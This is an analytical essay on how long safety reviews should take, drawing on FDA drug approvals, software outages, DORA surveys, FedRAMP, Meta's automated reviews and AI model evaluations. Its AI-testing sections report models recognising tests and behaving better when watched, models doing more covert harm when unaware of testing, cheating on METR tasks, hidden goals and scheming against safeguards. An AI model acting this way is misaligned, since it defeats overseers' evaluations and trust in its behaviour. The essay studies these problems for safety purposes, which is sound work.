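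In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its review deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. They counted how many later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. The FDA found mistakes in their data, and they published a correction. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the original and corrected results.

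| | Approved near the deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Severe safety problems, first version | 14% | 3% |
| Severe safety problems, corrected version | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The corrected percentages amount to about 13 near-deadline drugs with severe problems and 11 others. If the near-deadline drugs had done as well as the others, about four of them would have had severe problems, so the finding depends on roughly nine drugs. With numbers this small, a few recording errors matter. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said many were also missing from the FDA's own records.

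Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeated the analysis with more years of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). They first checked whether the deadlines changed the FDA's behaviour. Among drugs with a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had fallen to a twelfth of that peak, which did not exist before the law.

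They then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after approval, adjusting for the disease each drug treated, how new that kind of treatment was, and the company's experience. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning. For example, if 5% of other drugs got such a warning, about 15% of these would. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high, but that figure is uncertain because withdrawals are rare.

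The regulator's side disputes this result as well. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, write that the 2012 data contain clear errors and that the analysis omits obvious alternative explanations. With cleaned data and additional variables, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also answered the 2008 study, so both sides had a reputation to defend.

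Other researchers have since found a similar pattern. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports on a study of 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Half had been on the market for more than 11.7 years. The researchers counted 123 safety events, nearly all of them new black box warnings or FDA safety notices. Drugs approved near the review deadline had a significantly higher rate of these events.

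*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* reports that regulators around the world approve unusually many drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, and that those drugs have more adverse effects afterwards, including deaths. Difficult drugs may both take until the deadline to review and cause more trouble later, but a drug doesn't become harder to assess because it is December. Hurried work is therefore a more likely explanation, unless reviewers tend to leave their hardest cases until the end of the year.

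Hurried approvals probably did let through more problems, but none of these studies found that longer reviews are safer in general. For example, a drug that the FDA approved in its fifth month of review is in the safer group in the comparison, while one approved in its tenth month is not. Safety seems to depend on whether the reviewers had finished when they had to decide.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that review suffers most in its last stage, when the FDA and the company work out what the label should warn about and how to manage the risks. Similarly, an AI developer that learns of a weakness from testers two days before launch has almost no time to build a filter or reconsider who should get access.

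### Updates that went to everyone at once

Time can also improve safety if a company uses it to release in stages. The security company CrowdStrike did this with new versions of Falcon, the program that protects its customers' computers. By CrowdStrike's account, each version went through automated tests and was then released to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everybody. Cautious customers could stay one or two versions behind.

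CrowdStrike also sent out small, frequent updates that Falcon used to recognise new threats, but it did not release these in stages. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it published one with a defect that its validation checks had missed. According to CrowdStrike's *PIR Executive Summary* (2024), the update crashed Windows computers that were online before 05:27. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines.

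If CrowdStrike had run the same checks for another week, the update would presumably have passed again. Installing it on a real computer would have revealed the fault almost immediately, because the computer would have crashed, and one machine in CrowdStrike's own office might have been enough. If the company had first sent the update to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed and waited an hour, only about 85,000 would have crashed.

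By 6 August, CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) listed extra deployment stages and acceptance checks as finished. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reported that the company also promised to release future rapid updates first to a small "canary" group of computers.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on 5 December 2025. It was gradually rolling out protection against a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so staff turned the tool off. Cloudflare says they did this through a system that sends settings to the whole network at once. For about 25 minutes, the network failed to serve traffic for 28% of the applications behind it.

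Less than three weeks earlier, a faulty configuration file had spread through Cloudflare's network and disrupted it for about two hours and ten minutes. The company then put a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small" ahead of all its other work (Cloudflare, 2025).

Both companies had a good reason for their fast channels. Attackers may exploit a newly discovered flaw within hours, so a slow update leaves customers unprotected. But a staged release can add only half an hour, if the update goes to 1% of computers for ten minutes and then 10% for twenty before going to everyone. Cloudflare released its urgent change gradually, and the change it released instantly only switched off a tool that nobody needed at that moment.

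Building the stages also takes work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* argues that gradual rollouts of settings slow development and make little sense for smaller companies. The benefit is also hard to see, because a company rarely publishes a post-mortem about a fault it caught on a few computers. The outages show how a staged release can limit damage, but not how often it does.

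AI companies also have fast channels, as the overnight change to Grok's instructions showed. Releasing to a small group first would help less with a chatbot than with Falcon, unless somebody reads the conversations, because a chatbot's failures are harder to notice than a crashed computer. The users who tried OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update liked it, and the insurer's agent could show a customer somebody else's medical letter without triggering an alert.

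### More approval without fewer failures

The main evidence against the view that more review time makes releases safer comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys people who build and run software. For *Accelerate* (2019), DORA asked respondents whether significant changes needed approval from a senior manager or a board outside the team. Respondents at organisations with this requirement were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group for software delivery. DORA found no evidence that their changes failed less often.

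If that result carries over to AI, an extra approval stage could delay a release by weeks without making it safer. DORA suggests that people far from a change may not understand its consequences. Slow approval also leads teams to release changes in larger batches, which DORA found were linked to more failures.

The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against slow approval than it seems, because DORA sorts organisations partly by how quickly and how often they release software, and an approval process that takes weeks makes an organisation slow almost by definition. The more important finding is that failures were no rarer, though a survey can't easily establish why.

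Companies with fragile systems may be more likely to add outside approval. In the invented example below, outside approval prevents 40% of failures at every company that uses it. But 80% of the companies that require it have fragile systems, compared with 20% of those that don't.

| | Changes that fail without outside approval | Changes that fail with it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with fragile systems | 20% | 12% |
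| Companies with sturdy systems | 5% | 3% |
| All companies in the survey | 8% | 10.2% |

A researcher who saw only the last row would conclude that approval makes failures more common. DORA's survey may not have this problem, but its result alone isn't enough to rule it out.

The link between batch size and failure rate is partly arithmetic. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of breaking something. If a team releases 20 changes one at a time, about 2% of its releases will fail. If it releases all 20 together, that release has a 33% chance of failing, although the expected number of broken changes is the same. Large batches still do harm, because engineers must work out which of the 20 changes caused the failure, but the failure rate overstates that harm.

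DORA also says earlier research found heavy approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean that heavier approval went with fewer failures. This is probably a slip, because a few lines later DORA describes the earlier research as consistent with its own result.

The finding is still cited, but later work has done little to test it. DORA's current guidance on change approval still relies on the 2019 survey. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020), based on a separate survey, links effective change management to automated testing and much less manual approval. This evidence has the same weakness, because companies that automate their tests well may differ in many other ways.

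Neither survey supports abolishing review. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change while the team is still working on it, with automated tests to catch mistakes and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. It also found that people who understood their organisation's approval process were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group for delivery. In 2019, DORA counted changes that went wrong in use as failures. A model that gives dangerous biological advice may work perfectly by that measure, so the survey provides little evidence about reviews designed to find such dangers.

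### What happened when AI sped up the coding

Later DORA surveys covered AI tools, and the analyst firm RedMonk (2025) compared the 2024 and 2025 results. In 2024, teams that used AI more tended to deliver less software. In 2025, such teams tended to deliver more, but their releases were still less stable. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) suggests that teams have adapted to the speed but the systems around them have not yet done so.

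We would expect this if code now arrives faster than people can check it. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, October 2026) described teams under pressure from reviews and worried about reliability. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) relays a similar warning from DORA's May 2026 report that organisations without strong reviews and clear workflows get more chaos from AI.

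However, He and colleagues found no rise in reversed changes despite the drop in human review. Many faults never lead to a reversal, and DORA relies on self-reported data, so neither result is conclusive. Even if AI makes software less stable, better automated tests might help more than giving each reviewer another day.

### Why extra days at the end may find little

More testing reduces random error, but it does not correct a test that measures the wrong thing, and several problems with AI testing are of this kind.

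Models can recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026) calls this evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use and respond differently, such as by behaving more safely. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives rates of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for some experimental models. The models looked for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader required. A model did more covert harm when researchers removed its awareness of being tested, and less when they added awareness.

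Whether longer testing can make up for this depends on which tests the model recognises. If it recognises a random 20.6% of them and behaves well in those, testers need only 26% more tests to gather the same evidence. If it recognises 95%, they need 20 times as many. If it recognises every test for a particular danger, a year of testing will produce the same clean result as a day. A model may also recognise a test without writing that down, so the true rate could be higher than researchers can see.

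Training can make clean test results harder to interpret. A July 2026 study listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* found that the kind of reinforcement learning that companies use makes models more inclined to seek reward. A model that has learned to do whatever it thinks its grader wants may misbehave less in tests without being any safer in real use.

Testing the final version for longer also comes too late to prevent some harm. A longer wait before a launch would not have stopped the research model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that testers should examine the training process as well as the final checkpoint. Apollo is concerned about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Scheming may be easier to detect during training, perhaps because an earlier version is worse at hiding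 it, though Apollo accepts that it might be undetectable at both stages.

Some behaviour may appear only in real work. During limited, monitored use of an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods, OpenAI staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, and that companies also need monitoring and the ability to pause a model or go back to an earlier one. This favours a period of restricted use over rerunning the same tests, provided the restrictions hold.

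For other risks, no existing test is good enough to be worth running for longer. METR got two very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on whether cheating counted as failure. Another month of the same tasks would have made both estimates more precise, but METR still wouldn't have known which one to believe.

More time can still help testers. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that outside evaluators have too little time and too little access to models for rigorous tests. An evaluator with both could examine a model's inner workings or build a test that looks like ordinary work. With only a chat window, the same evaluator would probably achieve much less in two extra weeks.

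### How to spend ten more days

The benefit of more review time depends on what the reviewers do with it, as in the case of the insurer's agent. Suppose the agent starts with 30 faults, of which the current tests can reveal 20. The other ten need a new kind of test, such as hiding instructions in customers' letters. As in the earlier release model, each day of suitable testing finds about a tenth of the remaining faults it can reveal. The reviewers have run the current tests for 21 days, and the launch is postponed by ten days.

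| What happens in the ten days | Further faults found, on average |
|---|---|
| The agent waits in a queue | 0 |
| The reviewers repeat the current tests | 1.5 |
| They spend four days building a new test and six running it | 4.5 |
| They run a new test that somebody has already built | 6.3 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the GPT-4 testers could learn something important in their third month while another week of CrowdStrike's checks would have found nothing. They also show why an organisation can have both slow reviews and poor safety. When the insurer's review desk is overloaded, a two-month delay adds only as much safety as three days of review.

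A queue can make the review worse. Developers may change the agent while it waits, so that the reviewers test an old version, or they may add so many features that three days is no longer enough to review it. Waiting occasionally helps by accident, for instance if another company discovers the same weakness in the meantime. But the insurer could learn about that just as well while its reviewers were working.

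Finding a fault is only useful if the team still has time to act on it. OpenAI and SecureBio had that time with GPT-6.2 Astra, but a company that tests until the day of launch will have a longer list of weaknesses and no time to fix them. It would often do better to stop looking for new faults earlier and use the last few days for repairs and retests.

Some of the review time may also be more useful after launch. UK AISI recommends testing at intervals throughout a model's life, such as when a developer adds web search, lets the model take in longer texts or makes a major update. The insurer could keep three of its ten days for the spring, when the agent is due to start reading claim files. The reviewers can't test how it handles real letters before then, however long the company delays the launch.

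## Ways to make safe practice faster

The insurer could cut its two-week review to four days by doing most of the checks while the developers are still building the agent. This removes only waiting time. Dropping most of the checks would also cut the review to four days, but the agent would get less scrutiny, which creates the safety debt that a quicker review was supposed to prevent.

A faster safety procedure has usually cut waiting rather than scrutiny if somebody still looks for the same problems, has enough time to find them, and can stop the launch. Several of the proposals below cut some of both. Faster checks do not always lead to an earlier launch, because a company may test for as long as before and release the system with fewer faults.

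### Start earlier

Most software companies use Agile methods, building a product in short "sprints", often of a week. A safety check at the end of development comes after dozens of decisions that are hard to reverse. Kelts and Sharma (2023), in *Reconciling Agile Development With AI Safety*, proposed training people in security, privacy and ethics to work inside engineering teams, with an "ethics owner" on each team. At the insurer, that person might notice in the first week that the agent needs to read only one field of the claims database. The developers could then immediately request an account limited to that field and build the agent during the two-month wait. The arrangement works less well if the ethics owner reports to the manager who promised the launch date.

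AI companies began to try something similar with outsiders in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as outsiders who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. They can watch a model being trained, follow decisions about it and talk to staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, an evaluator with access only to the finished model can't find out whether the company's monitors cover every use.

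The first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced was the consulting firm Accenture, in September. A team from METR followed in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team had six members, and Anthropic gave them equipment and a place to work. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone would notice.

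Six people have about 520 working days between them in four months, compared with 60 in a ten-day testing window. They can do most of that work before the launch date is close. Evaluators would also spend less time just before launch learning how the company's systems work. But none of these companies or evaluators seems to have published an estimate of the time saved, and the final model still needs its own check. Embedding may improve the testing more than it speeds up releases.

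The first results from Anthropic also show how little the public may learn from outside assessments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it showed. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and more access could not settle which was right.

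OpenAI's terms also limit what evaluators can publish and see. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI instead gives each evaluator what it thinks a particular assessment needs, and an evaluator with a fixed list of documents is unlikely to discover a problem that nobody thought of when writing the list.

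Keeping evaluators independent is also difficult. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture helps clients deploy AI, so it has some interest in models reaching the market. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

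Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Google's own employees reviewed Bard, and the company launched it against their advice.

### Assess the company periodically

Evaluators can also avoid the rush before a launch by scheduling their work independently of launches. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) described a plan to periodically assess how likely each company is to lose control of its AI, looking at the whole company instead of a single model. METR would then combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.

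The first exercise covered February and March 2026, and METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* on 19 May. A second ran from August to October. METR now proposes to study three questions at each developer: what its internal incidents show about its models' alignment, whether its AI agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up its research. The answers depend on monitoring, staff and training methods as well as the newest model, so evaluators can work on them between launches. Anthropic alone released at least six models or new versions between February and November 2026, so two thorough assessments a year would give evaluators fewer deadlines than a short assessment for each release.

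However, a periodic assessment can come too late for the models it covers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days later. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in the meantime, and it released Mythos 5.2 four days after the review.

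An early warning is of little use to the public if it arrives after the next two releases, though Anthropic may have heard METR's view sooner. A company could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance that certain changes, such as a large jump in a model's ability to do research, would require an assessment before the next scheduled one. METR still tests some models around their release, including Opus 5.5, so the periodic exercises have not entirely replaced launch testing.

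### Automate the tests

Developers already run many automated tests on each checkpoint. Older test suites use the same questions every time and compare the scores, while auditing agents are more flexible. With Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. One model then plays the users and simulates the software tools in a long conversation with the model under test. Another model scores the transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones.

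If a tester needs 20 minutes for each conversation, 100 conversations take more than 33 hours. Agents can hold all 100 at once, so the results may be ready within an hour. The tester can then repeat the test on the next checkpoint, which few teams would have time to do by hand.

Automated audits also miss things. Anthropic reported in July 2025 that in 13% of attempts, an investigator agent discovered a goal researchers had hidden in a model. Combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. Newer agents probably do better, but the researchers in that experiment knew there was something to find and could tell when the agent had found it, whereas nobody knows the right answer before a real release.

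A test suite mostly finds the kinds of failure somebody thought to include. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. It could easily add one afterwards and run it on every later version, but that test would not catch the next unfamiliar problem. An auditing agent can follow up an odd answer, but it too starts from situations that people have described. Models may also recognise the tests, though better simulations make this harder. In one experiment, four models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did little better than guessing at telling simulated coding sessions from real ones.

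Kelts and Sharma warn of "teaching to the test", in which developers adjust a model until it passes automated checks. This is more likely if the same suite runs on every checkpoint, because developers see the scores each time. One defence is to hold some tests back. Suppose the insurer hides 100 of its 500 tests from the product team and runs them only before launch. If the agent passes 98% of the familiar tests and 85% of the secret ones, the high score comes partly from tuning the agent to the familiar tests. After a few launches, the insurer will need new secret tests.

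People still have to investigate the alarms. If 500 tests run on 20 checkpoints and 1% of the results are false alarms, checking those 100 alarms at 15 minutes each takes 25 hours. Anthropic had this problem when it reviewed training environments in spring 2026. Automation therefore works best if the company uses some of the time it saves to read results and invent new tests. If it cuts testers instead, its tests will run quickly but become outdated.

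### Test only what changed

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a shortcut for small updates. The code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. It normally requires signatories to have independent outsiders test their most capable models, but they can skip this for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risk they have already assessed and accepted.

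The developer has to satisfy three main conditions. It must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick but up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. And the developer must know of no change in the model's design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

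The exemption could save weeks of outside testing for a cheaper version of an existing model. Evaluators would then have more time for models that are new in important ways. There seems to be no public count of how often developers have used it.

An exemption for models similar to earlier ones relies on quick tests to decide whether slow tests are needed. METR could rely on quick tests for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated too often. When that happens, the developer should lose the exemption because it can't show that the new model is similar.

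Small increases in risk can add up as well. If each of 20 updates makes a model 2% riskier than the previous version, the last version will be about 49% riskier than the original, even though no single update looked important. Comparing each update with the last fully tested model, instead of the previous version, would reveal the accumulated increase.

The risk from a model can change even when the model stays the same. UK AISI also recommends new tests after important outside developments, because other people's research may let users get more capability out of an existing model. A developer that tracks only its own changes would miss these developments.

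The FDA, which also regulates medical devices, goes further and approves some changes to a device before the maker makes them. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and two years later the FDA issued final guidance for devices that use AI. A maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, the data and tests it will use for each one, the results an update must achieve, and the risks. Once the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the maker can release the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

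The FDA aims to decide on a typical application for a moderately risky device within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. A maker whose plan covers three updates a year could avoid three such waits. The plan adds work at the start, because the maker has to write it and the FDA has to review it. It reduces waiting more than scrutiny, because the maker still has to run every test in the plan.

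Here is how the insurer might use such a plan for its agent. The conditions are invented.

| Change | Approved in advance? | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| New wording in standard answers | Yes | The agent still passes the 300 standard questions |
| Answers in Spanish | Yes | Equal accuracy on translated questions, and a Spanish speaker reads 50 answers |
| A new underlying model | Only if all scores stay the same or improve | The standard questions, plus tests with hidden instructions |
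| Permission to pay claims | No | A full review |

A plan like this depends on how well the maker can predict the effects of an update. It suits a program that reads X-rays, where an update might add support for a new brand of scanner. But a new general-purpose language model can gain abilities that its developers didn't plan and may not discover for months, so the third row of the table is the most likely to go wrong. The agent could pass every listed test and still be better at following a stranger's instructions in a letter.

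### Make the safe way the easy way

Another approach is to do much of the review in advance, so people have little reason to avoid it. Companies do this for software with pre-approved platforms, which engineers sometimes call "paved roads". The insurer's reviewers could thoroughly check one platform, including its logins, records and filters. When a team built an agent on that platform, reviewers would only need to check what was specific to that agent.

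If this cut each review's work from three days to one, the desk could do 30 reviews a month instead of ten. By the earlier queue formula, with 9.5 requests a month, the average time from request to finished review would fall from 60 days to about a day and a half. Teams would probably request more reviews once reviews were quick, but even with 19 requests a month the average would be under three days. The reviewers would first need time to check the platform, which an overloaded desk may find hard to spare.

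The main danger is that a mistake in the platform affects every agent built on it. Ten separately built agents would probably have more flaws in total, but an attacker would have to find them one by one. The platform therefore deserves a much slower review than any single agent. It also has to be pleasant to use, because employees who already bypass their company's AI tools out of dislike won't switch to a platform just because it is safe.

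Short-lived permissions reduce the wait for access. A developer might ask to read one field in the claims database for two hours. If the request fits a rule that the database's owner has already approved, the system grants it within a minute, and the permission later expires automatically. A login that works for two hours on each of five days gives a thief 10 hours a week to use it, 94% less than the 168 hours a permanent login allows.

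Automatically granting temporary permissions on request removes the temptation to copy a powerful login into an agent's settings. It doesn't help much if the agent works around the clock and renews its permission automatically, or if the rules are so generous that nearly every request succeeds. A company can reduce these risks by keeping permissions narrow and sending unusual requests to a person.

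A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach. Anthropic added one to Claude Code, its coding agent, in October 2025. The agent can change files in the folder it is working in, but it needs permission to change anything outside that folder and can connect only to approved internet addresses. The computer's operating system enforces these limits, so they still apply if an attacker tricks the model. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%.

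The developer in the earlier example, who gets 200 requests a day, would then get 32, and reading them carefully would take eight minutes instead of 50. The remaining requests would also be more important, since they concern things outside the sandbox. Anthropic's figure comes from its own staff, who may work differently from other developers. It counts prompts, so it doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented.

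With sandboxes, too, people will rely on a protection that may have a hole in it, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments did in 2026. A developer who trusts the sandbox has less reason to watch the agent, so somebody should regularly try to break out of it, particularly after the company installs a more capable model. Even a perfect sandbox can't prevent an agent from damaging the files it is supposed to work on.

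### Speed up official approval

The clearest figures on faster approval come from the US government's Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which checks the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. When the 2025 fiscal year began in October 2024, nearly 90 services were waiting for authorisation. FedRAMP had planned to authorise 50 that year, so at that pace the last in line would have waited almost two years.

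FedRAMP (2025) reported in July that it had authorised more than 100 services in six months and that a review typically took less than five weeks. In its September summary of the fiscal year, FedRAMP (2025) reported an even shorter review time.

| | Before the changes | During fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Final review | More than a year, sometimes nearly two | Under 30 days by September |
| Services waiting for review | Nearly 90 | Under 15 in July |
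| Authorisations a year | Under 50 on average over five years | 131 by the traditional route |

FedRAMP's own account suggests that the improvement came from moving nearly all of the programme's staff to the backlog and putting most other work aside. FedTech (2026), by contrast, gives automation part of the credit for the five-week average. The improvement did coincide with the launch of FedRAMP 20x, a new procedure that relies on automated evidence, but by the end of September the 20x pilot had produced 13 authorisations, about a tenth of the number from the traditional route.

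Most of the time saved had been spent waiting in the queue. With 15 services waiting and 131 authorisations a year, the last in line waits about six weeks, even if each review takes as much work as before. But FedRAMP's board also changed the final review by letting reviewers concentrate on whether agencies had enough information to judge the risk, instead of trying to eliminate all risk themselves. This moved some scrutiny to the agencies, and FedRAMP had complained that a few overburdened agency security teams were holding up other approvals. The published figures cover only the number of authorisations and the days they took, so they can't show whether the services approved faster were any less secure.

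The 30 days also cover only the last stage. Under the traditional route, a company first needed an agency sponsor and could expect the whole process to take two to three years. FedRAMP 20x is supposed to shorten more of that process. Companies provide machine-readable evidence, and automated checks continue after approval. According to FedTech, the goal is to qualify some AI services within two months.

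The new procedure has been slower than planned. FedRAMP expected to open a formal 20x route for low- and moderate-risk services by the end of March 2026, but *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* (Bennet, 2026) reported that it finalised the rules in June. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported on 3 November that the AI search company Perplexity was the first to complete the full process at "Class C", the level closest to the old "moderate". Staff shortages may have contributed to the delay. FedRAMP had nearly ten unfilled full-time jobs in September 2025, during a federal hiring freeze, and called recruitment its biggest risk.

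Under newer rules, FedRAMP also lets providers make many significant changes to approved services, such as adding a feature, without asking first, as long as they tell their government customers. An industry group had complained in 2023 that approval for such a change took four to 12 months. In exchange, providers must look for weaknesses continuously and fix serious ones quickly. SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) reports that some companies said they lacked the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, replied in effect that such companies should not be selling to the government.

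This tradeoff seems reasonable for ordinary security flaws, which a provider can usually patch. A company that gets in faster but repairs flaws within days may leave its customers exposed for less time in total. The same tradeoff would be a poor one for an AI model with a dangerous ability that its developer does not know how to remove.

### Meta's instant decisions

In May 2025, the broadcaster NPR reported on internal documents describing Meta's plan to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and other risks. Until then, people had to approve most updates to apps such as Instagram and WhatsApp. *Meta plans to automate many of its product risk assessments* (Ha, 2025) relays NPR's explanation that a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission requires the company to conduct privacy reviews. The agreement does not seem to have prevented Meta from automating much of the work.

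OPB's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) describes Meta's new process, in which a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" listing the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launching, the team itself confirms that it has met these requirements. heise online's *Internal documents* dates the gradual introduction of the process to April and May 2025.

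Most updates would have almost no wait. Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human experts for new and complex issues, according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*. But the documents showed it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* adds that people could review high-risk cases but would not do so by default. Meta excluded decisions about the EU because of the bloc's oversight rules.

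A former Meta executive said the company was "creating higher risks", according to the headline of TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* (2025). Current and former employees told NPR that AI might miss serious problems that people would notice, according to Engadget's *Meta will reportedly soon use AI for most product risk assessments*. Another former employee objected that engineers are not privacy experts, which matters because the engineers' answers to the questionnaire largely determine the result.

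Meta's argument is stronger than it may look, because reviewers who no longer check trivial updates have more time for the rest. Suppose a company makes 1,000 updates a month, 50 of them with a serious problem, and its reviewers have 1,000 hours. If they check every update, they have one hour for each and find, say, 60% of the problems. If they check only the 100 updates that the questionnaire marks as risky, they have ten hours for each and find, say, 90% of the problems in those updates. In the table, the automated decisions catch no serious problems, which is probably too pessimistic.

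| Process | Serious problems that reach a reviewer | Serious problems found |
|---|---|---|
| People review everything | 50 | 30 |
| The questionnaire marks 40 of the 50 as risky | 40 | 36 |
| The questionnaire marks only 30 as risky | 30 | 27 |
| It marks 40, but half the reviewers have left and the rest find 75% | 40 | 30 |

With these invented numbers, automation finds more problems as long as the questionnaire sends at least two-thirds of them to a person and the company keeps its reviewers. But in October 2025, The New York Times reported that Meta had cut more than 100 jobs in its risk review organisation. Meta told staff that it needed fewer people in some roles because more reviews were automated. Meta therefore used at least part of the time saved to cut costs instead of studying the difficult cases more closely.

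EMARKETER also cites a report that privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches. If so, Meta was removing scrutiny as well as waiting time. A fast review can still stop a bad update if the reviewer can block it. But under the reported plan, the product team would both describe the risk and confirm that the team had dealt with it.

Outsiders can't tell how often the instant decisions are wrong. Meta could find out by having experts recheck a random selection of them without seeing the original result. If they checked 300 and found no serious problems, the true rate would very probably be below 1%. For the company in the example, up to nine of its 900 instant approvals a month could still have serious problems, so experts would have to recheck more decisions in areas such as risks to children.

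## Rules that fix a minimum time

Faster reviews reduce what a company gains by skipping them. A minimum wait before launch for every company also reduces that gain, because no company can launch sooner by testing less. In the earlier example, an insurer that bears a quarter of the cost of its agent's faults would test for 7 days and launch with about 20 of the original 40 faults. Suppose a law now makes every insurer wait 28 days before launching such an agent. The insurer no longer loses sales by testing during that time, so its only testing cost is the testers' pay. If that pay is $20,000 of the $100,000 that each day of delay used to cost, the insurer does best to test for 23 days, which leaves about four faults.

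The same law would be wasteful for an agent that started with only four faults, because it would cost the insurer $2.2 million in lost business to prevent at most $800,000 of harm. A minimum time therefore needs a sensible rule about which systems it covers.

### Twenty business days

Two documents quoted by Chen already suggest 20 business days, or four weeks, for testing AI models. Appendix 3.4 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a 2025 standard for external evaluation, describes the same period as "often necessary" when evaluators assess "substantially novel systems".

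Neither sentence sets a firm minimum. "Most" and "often" leave room for shorter tests, and a developer that allows ten days can argue that its model is not substantially new. The code is voluntary and exempts some small updates from outside testing. AEF-1 is not a law either, so it applies only if developers and evaluators agree to follow it.

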